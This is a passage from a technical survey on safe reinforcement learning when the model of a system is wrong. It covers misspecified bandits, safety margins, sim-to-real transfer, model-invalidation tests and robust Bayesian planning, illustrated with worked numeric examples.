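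Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, define when this kind of problem is feasible. They study x′ = a·x + b·u plus random noise, where the designer knows only a range for a and a range for b. Let Θ be the set of all pairs (a, b) within these ranges. The problem is feasible if there is a single controller C such that, for every pair in Θ,

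P( D₁ ≤ a·xₜ + b·C(Hₜ) ≤ D₂ at every step t ) ≥ 1 − δ.

D₁ and D₂ are the limits on the expected next position, and Hₜ is the history so far. The controller can respond to what it observes, but the same controller must work for every pair. In the example at 0.9, each value of b has a safe controller, but no single controller is safe for both.

Schiffer and Janson remark that many algorithms guarantee safety, but that to their knowledge nobody had quantified exactly how much prior information is needed. They do give an amount that is sufficient when the noise has a known maximum size w. The controller picks any a and b from the ranges and sets u = −(a/b)·x, which would bring the expected position to zero if the guess were right. With limits at −D and D, and ignoring a term that shrinks as the run gets longer, this controller is safe if the wider of the two ranges has a width of at most

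D / [ (1 + a_max/b_min)·(D + w) ].

With D = 1, w = 0.5, a_max = 1.2 and b_min = 0.8, the maximum width is about 0.27. Suppose a designer knows that a is exactly 1.2 but only that b lies between 0.8 and 1.2. That range is 0.4 wide, so it fails the test. Yet the problem is feasible, because the controller u = −x keeps the expected position within 0.6 of zero for every b in the range. The formula can therefore require more knowledge than a learner needs.

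Experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that a small change in prior knowledge can greatly affect exploration. They simulated an object moving along a line, with its position and speed on a grid. The initial model gave the next state only to within 2 grid units, except in a small area around rest, where it was exact. When this area had a radius of 2 in the state, the learner eventually certified everything it could have certified with perfect knowledge. With a radius of 1 it certified only 0.44%, and with no such area 0.04%. The assumed Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, whose true value was 1.73, had a similar effect. The learner certified everything with an assumed value of 1.90, but only about 1% with 2.00.

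### Safe with the truth outside the model set

Yang and colleagues state that a learner can stay safe even if its uncertainty set excludes the true dynamics, provided that its model is pessimistic about safety. In the first example, where x′ = x + b·u, the designer believed that b was between 0.8 and 1.2. If the true b is 0.5, the largest allowed input moves the system from x = 0.5 to only 0.71, which is still safe.

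They give each combination of state x and action u a danger score G(x, u) = γᴺ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.9. N is the number of steps until a violation if the learner acts as well as possible and the model's uncertain transitions turn out as badly as possible. A state that already violates the constraint scores 1, and a violation three steps away scores 0.73. If the learner can avoid a violation forever, the score is 0. The condition is that, for every x and u,

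max_{x̃′ ∈ F(x,u)} min_{u′} G(x̃′, u′) ≥ min_{u′} G(f(x,u), u′).

F(x, u) is the set of next states that the model allows, and f(x, u) is the real next state. The worst next state in the model must be at least as dangerous as the real one, assuming the best possible action afterwards. The paper's text uses the word "lower", but the formula correctly requires the model's worst score to be at least as high.

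Yang and colleagues neither prove nor test this condition, but the argument is short. The learner takes only actions with a score of 0. After such an action, every next state in the model offers another action with a score of 0. The condition implies that the real next state also offers one, so the learner can continue without ever violating the constraint.

Whether an error is pessimistic depends on the system. A weak actuator is harmless in the first example because only the actuator can move the system towards the limit. In the drifting system, where x′ = 1.2x + b·u, the actuator has to pull the system back. At x = 0.9, an input of −0.1 is safe for every b between 0.8 and 1.2. If the true b is 0.5, the same input leaves the system at 1.03, above the limit. Similarly, a car designer should assume a strong engine and weak brakes. A designer can't verify the full condition without knowing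 the true dynamics, but can often choose the direction of the likely error.

### What recent methods assume

*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) starts without a model of the dynamics. The user supplies at least one control known to be safe and at least one that leaves the system where a reset is possible. In the simplest case, these are the same control. The method also assumes smooth dynamics and known bounds on the RKHS norms of the functions that describe safety and the possibility of a reset.

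| Method | What it assumes about the dynamics | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Brogat-Motte and colleagues, June 2025 | Unknown but smooth | Known safe controls, known resetting controls, norm bounds |
| Prajapat and colleagues, September 2025 | Unknown, with a known norm bound and limited rates of change | Bounded noise and a set where the system can remain safe |
| Yang and colleagues, February 2026 | Unknown, but within an initial set of models, without noise and with a known Lipschitz constant | A non-empty region that is safe under every model in the set |
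| Murali and colleagues, September 2026 | Known exactly | Safe seed states and a known Lipschitz constant for the safety function |

The methods also give different guarantees. Prajapat and colleagues and Murali and colleagues limit the probability of any violation during the whole run. Brogat-Motte and colleagues limit only the probability of being outside the safe region at each moment, which is a weaker guarantee.

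Their method also requires resets, which limits where it applies. They note that drones can usually be reset during training, but a batch chemical reactor can often be reset only before irreversible reactions begin. Prajapat and colleagues' method needs no resets, but the user must know a bound on the norm of the dynamics, and that norm is as hard to observe as the norm of a safety function.

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) estimates the model's error from sampled trajectories instead of assuming a bound on it. A new policy may visit places where the model is less accurate, so the method collects new trajectories as the policy changes. Estimating the error therefore requires running the system.

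### From simulator to hardware

Many robots learn in a simulator, and their behaviour on hardware shows what happens when the simulator is wrong. A common precaution is domain randomization, which trains a policy on many versions of the simulator with different physical properties, such as mass or friction. This helps only if the real robot behaves enough like the simulated ones.

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained policies entirely in simulation, then tested each one on real robots, with five trials on a remote-controlled race car and ten on a four-legged robot. The legged robot incurred a cost at each time step when any joint was in the outermost quarter of its range, where the legs might collide. The constraint limited the expected total cost, so the experiment tested average safety. Policies trained with domain randomization met the limit in simulation but violated it on both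 real robots.

The researchers also trained policies with stricter cost limits to leave a margin. On the real car, policies trained with limits of 7.5 and 0 still violated the original constraint. The training algorithm failed to find a policy that met the limit of 0.

Their own method, SPiDR, adds a penalty to the cost wherever versions of the simulator predict different next states. It met the constraint on both robots, and the legged robot completed every trial without falling. With an existing robust method, the legged robot followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the others. This comparison favours SPiDR because the other method was trained on only one version of the simulator.

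SPiDR's theorem guarantees safety if the penalty is large enough to cover the real gap between simulator and robot. Disagreement between simulators can't show whether it is, because they may all share the same error, so the user has to choose a weight for the penalty. SPiDR recommends starting with a large weight on the real robot and lowering it until the measured cost is close to the limit. The first trial is safe only if the initial weight is large enough, which the user must judge from knowledge of the simulator.

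Even a tiny mismatch between simulator and reality can cause a violation if a policy uses the whole safety budget. As and colleagues construct an example in which the more rewarding action leads to an unsafe state with probability, say, 51% in every simulator and 52% in reality. If the budget allows exactly 51%, training selects this action and the real robot exceeds the budget. The violation is small here, but the training objective does not reward leaving a margin for model error.

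Mismatch can also greatly reduce performance. In *UniBYD* (2025), a robot hand succeeded in more than 95% of attempts in simulation and 62% on the real robot. These figures measure task success, not safety violations.

### State variables missing from the model

A wider range for b would have prevented the violation at b = 1.6. It doesn't help if the model leaves out a variable. Suppose the system in the first example also has a velocity v, and its true dynamics are

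v′ = 0.5v + u and x′ = x + v′.

The designer's model is still x′ = x + b·u. At x = 0.9 and v = 0.4, the system coasts to 1.1 with zero input, which is above the limit. The model predicts that it will stay at 0.9, because b is multiplied by zero, so even allowing b to range from −100 to 100 would not make the predictions include 1.1.

As and colleagues found the same problem in a simulated race car. They trained policies on a simple model of the car and tested them on one that added tyre forces and detailed motor dynamics. Policies trained with domain randomization violated the constraint even when the throttle setting's range was widened from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. SPiDR was the only method they tested that met the constraint. Its penalty probably helped by making the car drive more cautiously, since the training simulators did not include the tyre forces. The theory behind the penalty assumes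 that the real dynamics are close to the average of the simulators. It doesn't cover an outcome that is possible in reality but has zero probability in every simulator.

A designer who suspects a missing variable can add a general error term:

x′ = x + b·u + e, with |e| ≤ 0.2.

This covers the missing velocity as long as v stays between −0.4 and 0.4. At x = 0.5, the largest allowed input falls from 0.417 to 0.25. However, velocity builds up from earlier inputs, so a limit measured while the machine moved gently may be too low once the learner tries stronger inputs.

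A better model includes the velocity in the state, either measured or estimated from recent positions. If the velocity is left out, the learner can sometimes detect the omission before any harm occurs. In the original model, a zero input never moves the system, so if the system coasts from 0.2 to 0.4 after a zero input, that movement contradicts every value of b while the system is still far from the limit. A learner that compares its predictions with what happens could stop exploring at that point.

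## How guarantees degrade when the model is slightly wrong

The error term e in the last example allows for a model that is wrong by a limited amount. The same idea applies to whole classes of functions. A class is ε-misspecified if its best member g stays within ε of the true function f everywhere:

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every action x.

For a Gaussian process method, the class contains every function whose RKHS norm is at most B. Suppose a drone's score follows a smooth curve with a rapid ripple of height 0.05 on top. The rippled score may have a norm far above B, or no finite norm, but ε is still at most 0.05 if the class contains the smooth curve.

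Most theorems about ε-misspecification concern reward. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses an action and observes only that action's reward. The theorems bound its regret, the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best action.

### Wider confidence ranges

*Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Bogunovic and Krause, 2021) models each measurement as g(x) + m(x) + noise, where the misfit m(x) lies between −ε and ε. Repeating a trial averages out the noise but not the misfit, which is the same every time. The ordinary confidence range keeps narrowing as if every error were noise, so it can end up excluding the true function.

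They prove that after t measurements the misfit shifts the estimate at x by at most ε·√(t/λ)·σ(x), where λ is the assumed noise variance. A valid range for g is therefore

μ(x) ± (β + ε·√(t/λ))·σ(x).

With λ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the multiplier must grow by 10 after 100 measurements and by 32 after 1,000.

The extra width of the range depends on where the learner measures. If all t measurements are at one setting, σ there is about √(λ/t), so the extra width is about ε. If the learner spreads them evenly over 25 settings that the kernel treats as unrelated, σ at each setting is five times as large and the extra width is 5ε. Far from all the data, σ hardly shrinks, so the extra width keeps growing with √t.

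With these wider ranges, the regret after T steps is of order

√T·(B√γ_T + γ_T) + ε·T·√γ_T,

leaving out the dependence on δ. Here γ_T is the maximum information gain, a measure of how much T measurements can reveal about the function. For a smooth kernel it grows slowly, so the first part becomes negligible per step. The second part costs about ε√γ_T per step, however long the run.

Some of this loss is unavoidable. Let f be 0 everywhere except at one point, where it equals ε. The constant function 0 belongs to the class and is within ε of f. A learner searching a continuous range will almost certainly never choose that point, so it sees only zeros and loses ε at every step.

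The algorithm behind this bound requires ε as an input, but Bogunovic and Krause's second algorithm does not. In each round, it measures the most uncertain settings and discards any setting that looks clearly worse under the ordinary, narrower ranges. Because these ranges may be invalid, the algorithm can discard the best setting, but a nearly optimal one always survives. Its regret bound has the same form, up to logarithmic factors.

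### Features that are approximately right

Many methods describe each action by numbers called features and model its reward as a weighted sum of them. A small misfit at one action can then cause a large error at another. If dose is the only feature and all the data come from a dose of 0.1, a misfit of 0.05 there changes the fitted slope by 0.5, so the prediction at a dose of 1 is off by 0.5.

In *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019) use this effect to make a standard algorithm fail. For the first half of the run, the algorithm can choose only tiny actions, and the model's misfit reverses the sign of their rewards. For the rest of the run, it rejects, with high confidence, a larger action worth about 0.5 in favour of one worth 0.

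Well-chosen trials limit the prediction error caused by the model's misfit to about √d times the size of that misfit. A prediction is a weighted sum of measurements, and in the worst case the misfits at those measurements all push it in the same direction. Lattimore and colleagues show how to choose the trials so that the absolute values of the weights sum to at most √(2d).

Demanding more accuracy can greatly increase the number of trials a learner needs. For some sets of 1,000 features, finding an action within 2ε of the best takes about 18 trillion trials, even without noise. If the learner accepts a loss of 92ε, about 7,700 trials are enough, however many actions there are. *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (2023) reduces the multiple of ε when only a few features matter.

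The lower bound builds on *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019), which studies a tree with two choices at every level and a reward at only one final state. Each state has a nearly random feature vector. Some weighted sum of these features predicts every value to within a small error, but the learner doesn't know the weights, and the features barely help it find them. With 30 levels, 33,000 features and an error of 0.1, the learner needs on the order of a billion attempts to find the reward, even if it knows everything else about the tree. A function class can therefore contain an accurate function that the learner has no practical way to find.

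In reinforcement learning, errors also build up over time. Lattimore and colleagues analyse a learner that can query a simulator from any state. If about N future steps matter, their bound on the lost value is of order ε·√d·N², where d is the number of features and ε is the error in approximating values with them. With 100 features, N = 100 and ε = 0.001, this is 100, the largest total reward possible, so the bound guarantees nothing even though the features are accurate to a thousandth.

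This amplification does not occur in ordinary prediction. If test cases come from the same distribution as the training data, the average squared error after n samples is of order d/n + ε², so the misfit term is not multiplied by d. A learner that chooses its own actions, however, needs accuracy at particular points, and these may be the points where the model is worst.

### Large errors in rarely visited places

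*On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Yang, 2023) replaces the uniform limit ε with a local limit ζ. For every policy, the average misfit over the states and actions it visits must be at most ζ. The averages of the misfit's square, cube and fourth power must also be at most ζ², ζ³ and ζ⁴, respectively.

Suppose the model is off by 1 in a single state and exact elsewhere, and no policy spends more than one step in 10,000 in that state. The fourth-power condition requires ζ⁴ to be at least 0.0001, so ζ can be as small as 0.1, even though the uniform error is 1. Over K episodes, the regret is of order √K + Kζ, times a factor that depends on the episode length and the complexity of the model class.

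Li and Yang also handle an unknown ζ. Their procedure trains with ζ = 1, then 1/2, 1/4 and so on. If the estimated reward changes too much between rounds, it goes back to the last policy that passed this check.

### Improvements in 2025 and 2026

Maran and Szepesvári (2026), in *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization*, remove the factor √γ_T from the misspecification term under extra conditions on the kernel. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret becomes

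√(γ_T·T) + ε·T.

Their algorithm divides the range into boxes and fits a separate model in each, so a misfit in one box can't distort estimates in another. It splits a box once it contains enough data. The widely used Matérn kernels meet the conditions. For a controller with seven parameters and a Matérn kernel of smoothness 5/2, √γ_T is about 15 after 10,000 trials, ignoring constants and logarithms, so removing this factor can make a large difference. The user still has to supply ε and B. No algorithm can remove the factor for every kernel, because kernel methods include the feature-based problems in which the factor √d is unavoidable.

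Maran and Szepesvári also study data drawn independently from a fixed distribution. With enough data, the remaining error is about (Λ + 1)·ε, where the Lebesgue constant Λ is the largest factor by which the fitting procedure can magnify a bounded error. In 2025 they showed that the corresponding constant exactly determines how much error is amplified in least-squares regression. In the new paper, they show that for some kernels Λ grows only logarithmically as the fit becomes more flexible. A safe learner can't rely on this result because it chooses each trial based on earlier ones, so its data aren't independent.

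*Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) gives a regret bound for bandits in which the situation changes at each step, and the bound still includes an added error term for misspecification.

### Why hard safety behaves differently

Regret adds up losses over a run, so the effect of a few early mistakes on the average loss becomes negligible as the run gets longer. Misspecification causes a loss that continues throughout the run, but this may be acceptable if the loss is small.

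An action is safe only if its safety value is at or above the threshold h. More aggressive settings often perform better, so the best safe setting may have a safety value of exactly h. A model error of 0.05 can then lead the learner to choose a setting whose true safety value is h − 0.05. The learner may lose little reward, or even gain some, but it has violated the hard safety constraint.

If the learner has valid bounds on g, it accepts only actions with g(x) ≥ h, so f(x) falls below h by at most ε. A shortfall of that size may do no damage if h is a cautious distance from a wall, but any shortfall matters if h marks the current at which a stimulator causes a seizure.

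Reward algorithms can also handle an unknown ε through trial and error. Bogunovic and Krause's method may discard the best setting, and Li and Yang's may run a poor policy before returning to a better one. A safe learner can't use trial and error to find out that its ε was too small, because a failed trial may cause the harm it had to prevent.

Local error limits are similarly risky. In the example with ζ = 0.1, the model could classify the rare state as safe when it is fatal, and even a small chance of entering that state at each step adds up over a long run.

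### Repairing the guarantee with a margin

Since f(x) ≥ g(x) − ε, any action with g(x) ≥ h + ε is safe. The learner doesn't know g, but the wider range gives a lower bound on it. It can therefore certify x if

μ(x) − (β + ε·√(t/λ))·σ(x) ≥ h + ε.

If the norm of g is at most B and the noise assumptions hold, the wider range contains g at every action and every step with probability at least 1 − δ. A learner that tries only safe seeds and actions that pass this test therefore stays safe for the whole run with at least the same probability. The margin on the right accounts for the misfit at x, and the extra width on the left accounts for the misfit in the data.

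The learner can't remove the margin by using the data more cleverly. Suppose it knows g exactly, and g(x) is below h + ε at some untried x. The true function could equal g everywhere else but be ε lower at x, which would put it below h and make x unsafe. Measurements at other actions can't rule this out.

The margin can greatly reduce the certified region. Let h = 0, and let the estimate fall linearly from 1 at the seed to 0 at a distance of 1. Suppose that after 100 measurements with λ = 0.01, σ = 0.03 and β = 15 along this stretch. The ordinary range takes up βσ = 0.45. Misspecification adds 3ε for the data and ε for the margin.

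| ε | Estimate needed for a certificate | Certified distance from the seed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 0.15 | 1.05 | None |

In the last row, even the seed fails the test, so the learner may use it only because the designer has declared it safe. The region loses a larger share of its volume when there are more parameters. If it is a ball in seven dimensions, reducing its radius from 0.55 to 0.35 leaves about 4% of the volume.

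Further measurements along the same stretch shrink σ roughly in proportion to 1/√t, so the 0.45 term falls towards zero, but the 4ε term remains. With ε = 0.25, no amount of data would certify anything in this example.

A learner that uses a slope limit can avoid the growing multiplier. If g changes by at most L per unit of distance, f changes by at most L·d(x, x′) + 2ε between two actions. The earlier rule for jumps then applies with J = 2ε:

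y − E − 2ε − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

This allowance stays the same however many measurements the learner takes, but it requires a valid L for g and a valid limit E on measurement errors.

### ε is also a structural prior

The repair replaces the assumption that the model class contains f with the assumption that it contains a function within ε of f. The new assumption is weaker and easier to believe, but the designer still has to choose ε before exploration starts. If the true misfit is 0.2 and the designer assumes 0.1, the proof fails just as it does with a norm bound that is too low.

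With many common kernels, an engineer can lower ε by raising B, but this widens the confidence ranges, and the engineer doesn't know which pairs of values are valid. Jumps in f are harder to accommodate. If f drops from 1 to −1, every continuous function is off by at least 1 somewhere near the drop. When the safety threshold is 0, a margin of 1 uses up the entire safe score of 1.

*Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch* (Roy, Xu and Pokutta, 2017) shows that standard algorithms trained in an imperfect simulator can settle on policies arbitrarily worse than the best one. The paper's robust versions of these algorithms protect against a set of possible simulator errors, but the user has to choose the size of that set in advance.

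### What a model-invalidation test can detect

A model-invalidation test checks whether new observations contradict a set of assumptions. The version in *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* works as follows:

1. Use earlier data, a Lipschitz constant and noise limits to compute the highest and lowest value the unknown function could have at each input.
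2. Record a new run of the system.
3. Search for noise values within the limits that would make the new run fit between these bounds. If there are none, reject the model.

Suppose the learner assumes that L = 2 and that measurement errors are at most 0.1, and it has measured 1 at x = 2. Under these assumptions, a new measurement at x = 2.3 must lie between 0.2 and 1.8. A result of 0.1 would therefore prove that at least one assumption is wrong, but it wouldn't show whether L is too low, the noise limit is too low or the system has changed since the earlier measurement.

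A result of 1 contradicts nothing, but is also consistent with L = 50. The paper therefore describes its test as suitable for rejecting models but not for validating them. Leaving out some earlier data makes the test faster and keeps its rejections valid, but the test will miss more wrong models.

An engineer can test ε in a similar way by finding the smallest value for which some function in the class fits all the data. If the other assumptions hold, this value is a lower bound on the true ε. As with L and B, however, safety requires an upper bound, which the data do not provide.

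A model's true error can be much larger than the error estimated from data, because a safe learner collects data only inside the certified region. Suppose the sideways force on a car's tyres, in suitable units, equals the steering angle in degrees up to 5, then stays at 5 as the tyres slide. A learner that has steered only up to 5 degrees can fit thousands of measurements perfectly with a straight line, so the smallest error bound ε consistent with its data is 0. Over angles up to 8 degrees, even the best straight line through zero misses the true force by up to about 1.2. More measurements at angles up to 5 degrees would not reveal this error and would make the wrong model look better supported.

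As with a Lipschitz constant that is too low, small steps can reveal such an error in time, unless the true function drops suddenly. If measurement errors are at most 0.1, a trial at 5.3 degrees gives a measured force of at most 5.1, while the model predicts 5.3. The learner can then stop while the shortfall is still small.

After a test rejects the model's assumptions, certificates for untried settings are no longer reliable because they depend on those assumptions. Unless the system has changed, the learner can return to settings it has measured directly and found safe, and stay there until the designer chooses a larger ε or a different model.

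## Robust Bayesian reinforcement learning

Most methods described so far require the designer to commit to one model class and one set of limits. In Bayesian reinforcement learning, the designer instead lists many possible environments and gives each a prior probability. The learner updates these probabilities as data arrive and plans with the resulting posterior, so an environment that the designer considers unlikely can still influence the plan. Robust Bayesian methods add caution in case the probabilities are misleading, but they can only account for possibilities that the designer has included in some form.

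### Planning with a prior

Suppose a rover slips on either 5% or 20% of its moves, and the designer gives the two rates equal probability. The rover first drives on level ground, where slips are harmless. A move without a slip is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, times as likely under the 5% rate as under the 20% rate. After 13 such moves in a row, the probability of the 5% rate has risen to about 90%.

The rover must now choose between a detour, which earns nothing, and a shortcut along a ledge, which earns 10 points but loses 100 if the rover slips. The shortcut is worth 5 points on average if the slip rate is 5%, and −10 points if it is 20%. Its average value over the posterior is 3.5 points, so a Bayesian learner takes it and accepts a 6.5% chance of slipping.

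Real problems have many unknown probabilities. A common choice of prior for them is the Dirichlet, which works like a table of imaginary observations. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) uses a Dirichlet prior with 12 imaginary moves in the intended direction and one in each of four others, so the initial estimate of a move's success rate is 75%. Each real move adds one to the matching count. After 84 successes in a row, the estimate is 96/100, or 96%.

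A fully Bayesian planner also considers how each future observation would change its posterior, so it can value an action for the information it would provide. This is rarely practical because the number of possible policies grows exponentially with the length of the run. Thompson sampling needs less computation. It draws one environment at random from the posterior and acts as if it were the true one. In the rover example, it would take the detour about one time in ten.

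### Planning for the worst case

A robust planner ignores the weights. It starts from an ambiguity set 𝒫 of possible environments and looks for the policy with the best worst-case result:

max over policies π of min over P in 𝒫 of V(π, P),

where V(π, P) is the expected total reward of policy π in environment P. If 𝒫 contains both slip rates, the shortcut is worth −10 points and the rover takes the detour.

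The size of the uncertainty set determines how cautious the planner is. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Derman, Mann and colleagues, 2019) describes a small task in which an agent chooses between a certain reward of 0.14 and a gamble that pays 1 with an unknown probability. This probability was 0.001, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9 in four successive periods. A robust planner that allowed for every probability always took the certain reward, which was the better choice only in the first and third periods.

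Most robust planners also assume that the worst case can differ from state to state, because this makes the calculation manageable. Suppose a steady wind blows from either the left or the right. The planner assumes a wind from the left wherever there is a cliff on the right, and a wind from the right wherever there is a cliff on the left. A steady wind can't blow from both directions, so the plan is more cautious than it needs to be.

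### Ambiguity sets from the posterior

A planner can build its ambiguity set from a posterior over transition probabilities. For each state and action, it includes enough of the likely values to cover, say, 99% of the posterior, then plans for the worst of them. If the rover had started with a uniform prior over its slip rate and seen 3 slips in 40 moves, the 99% upper limit on that rate would be about 22%.

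These sets can become very wide in larger problems. A grid with 400 states and 5 actions has 2,000 state-action pairs. To be 95% confident in all of them at once, the usual method requires 99.9975% confidence in each.

Petrik and Russel (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, reduce this excess caution. Their sets only need to be wide enough that, with high posterior probability, the worst case is no better than the truth for the value functions that matter to the plan, so they can leave out some plausible transition probabilities. If two landing spots are equally good, for example, the planner can ignore its uncertainty about which one the rover will reach. The algorithm alternates between computing a plan and adjusting the sets to its values. It protects against errors caused by limited data. Derman and colleagues note that it works on a fixed batch of data, requires a lot of computation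 and assumes that one unchanging environment produced the data.

Their own method updates the set while the agent acts. For each state and action, the set contains every probability distribution p with

‖p − p̄‖₁ ≤ ψ,

where p̄ is the posterior average and the left side adds up the absolute differences between the probabilities. For the rover, p̄ gives a 6.5% chance of slipping. With ψ = 0.1, the worst slip rate in the set is 11.5%, so the shortcut is worth −1.5 points.

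To keep exploring, the agent adds a random bonus to the worst-case value of each action. The bonus is a draw from a standard normal distribution multiplied by an estimate of the posterior uncertainty in that value. If this uncertainty is 4 points for the shortcut and zero for the detour, the rover takes the shortcut about 35% of the time, even though the shortcut's worst-case value is negative. The paper describes this as safe exploration, but the method does not guarantee safety.

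Derman and colleagues tested a neural network version of their method on a simulated rover that had to cross a 10 × 10 grid. During training, each move towards the goal had a 0.5% chance of ending the run in failure. An ordinary robust learner, whose ambiguity set contained 15 failure probabilities drawn from between 0 and 1, never failed but never reached the goal. Their method earned a high reward at 0.5% and still reached the goal in tests with a 20% failure probability. In a pole-balancing task, the pole's length changed from 0.75 to 1.25 during training. Their method returned to the maximum reward, while the robust learner never regained its earlier performance.

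Because ψ is fixed, the set does not shrink as data accumulate. The method therefore keeps some protection against a change in the dynamics if the designer chose a large enough ψ.

### Risk measures over the posterior

Many levels of caution lie between averaging over the posterior and planning for the worst case. One common measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result over the worst x% of cases, for a chosen x.

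*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) applies CVaR to the total reward of a run, which covers both uncertainty about the environment and bad luck within it. In the rover example, the shortcut ends with −90 points in 6.5% of cases and 10 points in the rest. The worst 10% of cases average −55 points, so the rover takes the detour. The algorithm treats planning as a game against an opponent that can make bad outcomes more likely, up to a limit, and searches the game by simulating many possible continuations.

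Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, use a quantile instead. For each action, the planner calculates the expected future reward under every environment in the posterior. It then uses the value at quantile α of this distribution in place of the average:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · quantile_α( expected value of the next state ).

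Here r is the immediate reward and γ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The shortcut's value to the rover is −10 points when α = 0.05 and 5 points when α = 0.5.

Their algorithm changes α during learning. It updates the posterior at random intervals, computes a new plan and follows it until the next update. At update k, an action with an average number of visits gets

α = 1 − c·ln(2k)/√k,

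unless this is below a minimum set by the designer. With c = 1, α is about 0.05 at the tenth update, 0.47 at the hundredth and 0.90 at the ten-thousandth. The algorithm is therefore cautious at first and optimistic later. It becomes optimistic sooner about rarely tried actions. An action with a tenth of the average number of visits already has α = 0.95 at the hundredth update. SafeOpt does the opposite and refuses to try an action until it has evidence that the action is safe. Song and colleagues themselves distinguish their work from safe exploration, since they aim to limit losses caused by unreliable estimates, not to avoid actions that are dangerous in themselves.

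They tested the algorithm on a 4 × 4 frozen lake with a shortcut that led into a hole 70% or 90% of the time. An agent in a hole had only a 20% chance of getting out at each step. Over 100 runs, the algorithm lost less reward relative to the best policy than a version of Thompson sampling. Among planners with a fixed α, 0.3 generally did better than 0.5, but 0.1 was sometimes worse than 0.3. Too much caution also hurt in a task where the agent had to swim up a river to reach a large reward. With ten positions along the river, planners with α fixed at 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 all stayed near the start.

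A low quantile also gives less assurance than it may seem to. Song and colleagues prove that if the quantile α is 1 − 0.9^(1/S), where S is the number of states, then with 90% posterior probability the planner's estimate is a lower bound on a policy's value from every state. For the 16 states of the frozen lake, this α is about 0.0066, far below the quantiles in their experiments.

*Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Han, He and Liu, 2026) uses two risk measures. The inner one covers chance within a known environment, and the outer one covers uncertainty about which environment is the true one. If the outer measure is CVaR over the worst 20% of the posterior and the inner one is an ordinary average, the rover's shortcut is worth −2.5 points, because each of the two slip rates makes up half of that 20%.

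The algorithm alternates between collecting data and planning. To plan, it draws many environments from the updated posterior, calculates the inner risk of each action in each environment and combines the results with the outer risk measure, repeating this calculation until the values converge. The agent then follows the new policy but occasionally picks an action at random. Han and colleagues prove that the values approach the optimum for the training environment, to within a chosen tolerance. The proof requires the rate of random actions to stay above zero forever, which rules out hard safety if any available action is dangerous.

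In a betting game, agents trained with coins that landed heads 60% of the time and were tested with rates from 30% to 90%. The outer CVaR measure reduced the worst cost in these tests compared with an outer average. In a second test, agents used stock index data to hedge an option, which means trading the underlying asset to offset possible losses on the option. The robust version lost 401 yuan on one index and 190 on another. The version that used averages lost 96 and 99, and a standard hedging formula lost 455 and 253. Each comparison covers only one year of prices, so it provides little evidence about rare crashes, but the results do show that robustness can increase losses when the conditions it guards against do not occur.

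### Worst-case priors

The designer can also avoid choosing the weights. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) treats nature as an opponent that chooses the prior to maximise the learner's regret relative to a planner that knows the true environment. If nature minimised reward instead, it might pick an environment where every reward is zero, and the learner's choices would make no difference.

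Suppose the rover must choose once between the shortcut and the detour. The detour loses 5 points if the slip rate is 5%, and the shortcut loses 10 points if it is 20%. The best policy against the worst prior takes the shortcut with probability 1/3, because its expected regret is 3.3 points at either rate. Under the worst prior, the 5% rate has probability 2/3, and the two routes have equal expected regret.

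Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, for a finite list of environments, the policy with the lowest worst-case regret over all priors also has the lowest worst-case regret over single environments. This policy therefore protects against a wrong prior, but not against an environment missing from the list. It also doesn't guarantee safety. In the example, the rover takes the shortcut a third of the time even if the slip rate is 20%.

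Their general algorithm alternates between improving the policy and making the prior harder. For short problems with a finite list of environments, a second algorithm repeatedly rules out part of the range of possible priors. Each cut removes at least a third of what is left, with high probability, so ten cuts leave less than 2%. In a bandit problem with two actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the worst prior was close to a Beta(0.8, 0.8) distribution for each action's success rate, which gives slightly more weight to rates near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1). In larger problems with infinitely many possible environments, the algorithm is not guaranteed to find the best policy, but its policy was the most robust of the three they compared across six priors.

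### What a Bayesian safety guarantee means

The guarantees for SafeOpt hold for every function in the assumed class. A Bayesian guarantee usually limits the risk averaged over the prior. Let p(e) be the weight of environment e and r(e) the probability that the algorithm violates the safety constraint there. The guarantee is

Σₑ p(e)·r(e) ≤ δ.

No term in the sum is negative, so the risk in the true environment e* is at most δ/p(e*). If δ = 0.01 and the true environment has a weight of 0.5, its risk is at most 2%. If its weight is 0.001, the bound is 10, which doesn't limit the risk because a probability can't exceed 1. With 1,000 equally likely environments, the algorithm could cause a disaster every time it runs in ten of them and still meet the guarantee. To limit the risk to 5% in an environment with a weight of 0.001, the designer would need δ = 0.00005.

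With a continuous prior, each environment has zero weight, so the bound applies only to groups of environments. If a group has total weight p, the average risk within it is at most δ/p. A prior that covers every computable environment gives each one some weight, but usually far too little for the bound to be useful.

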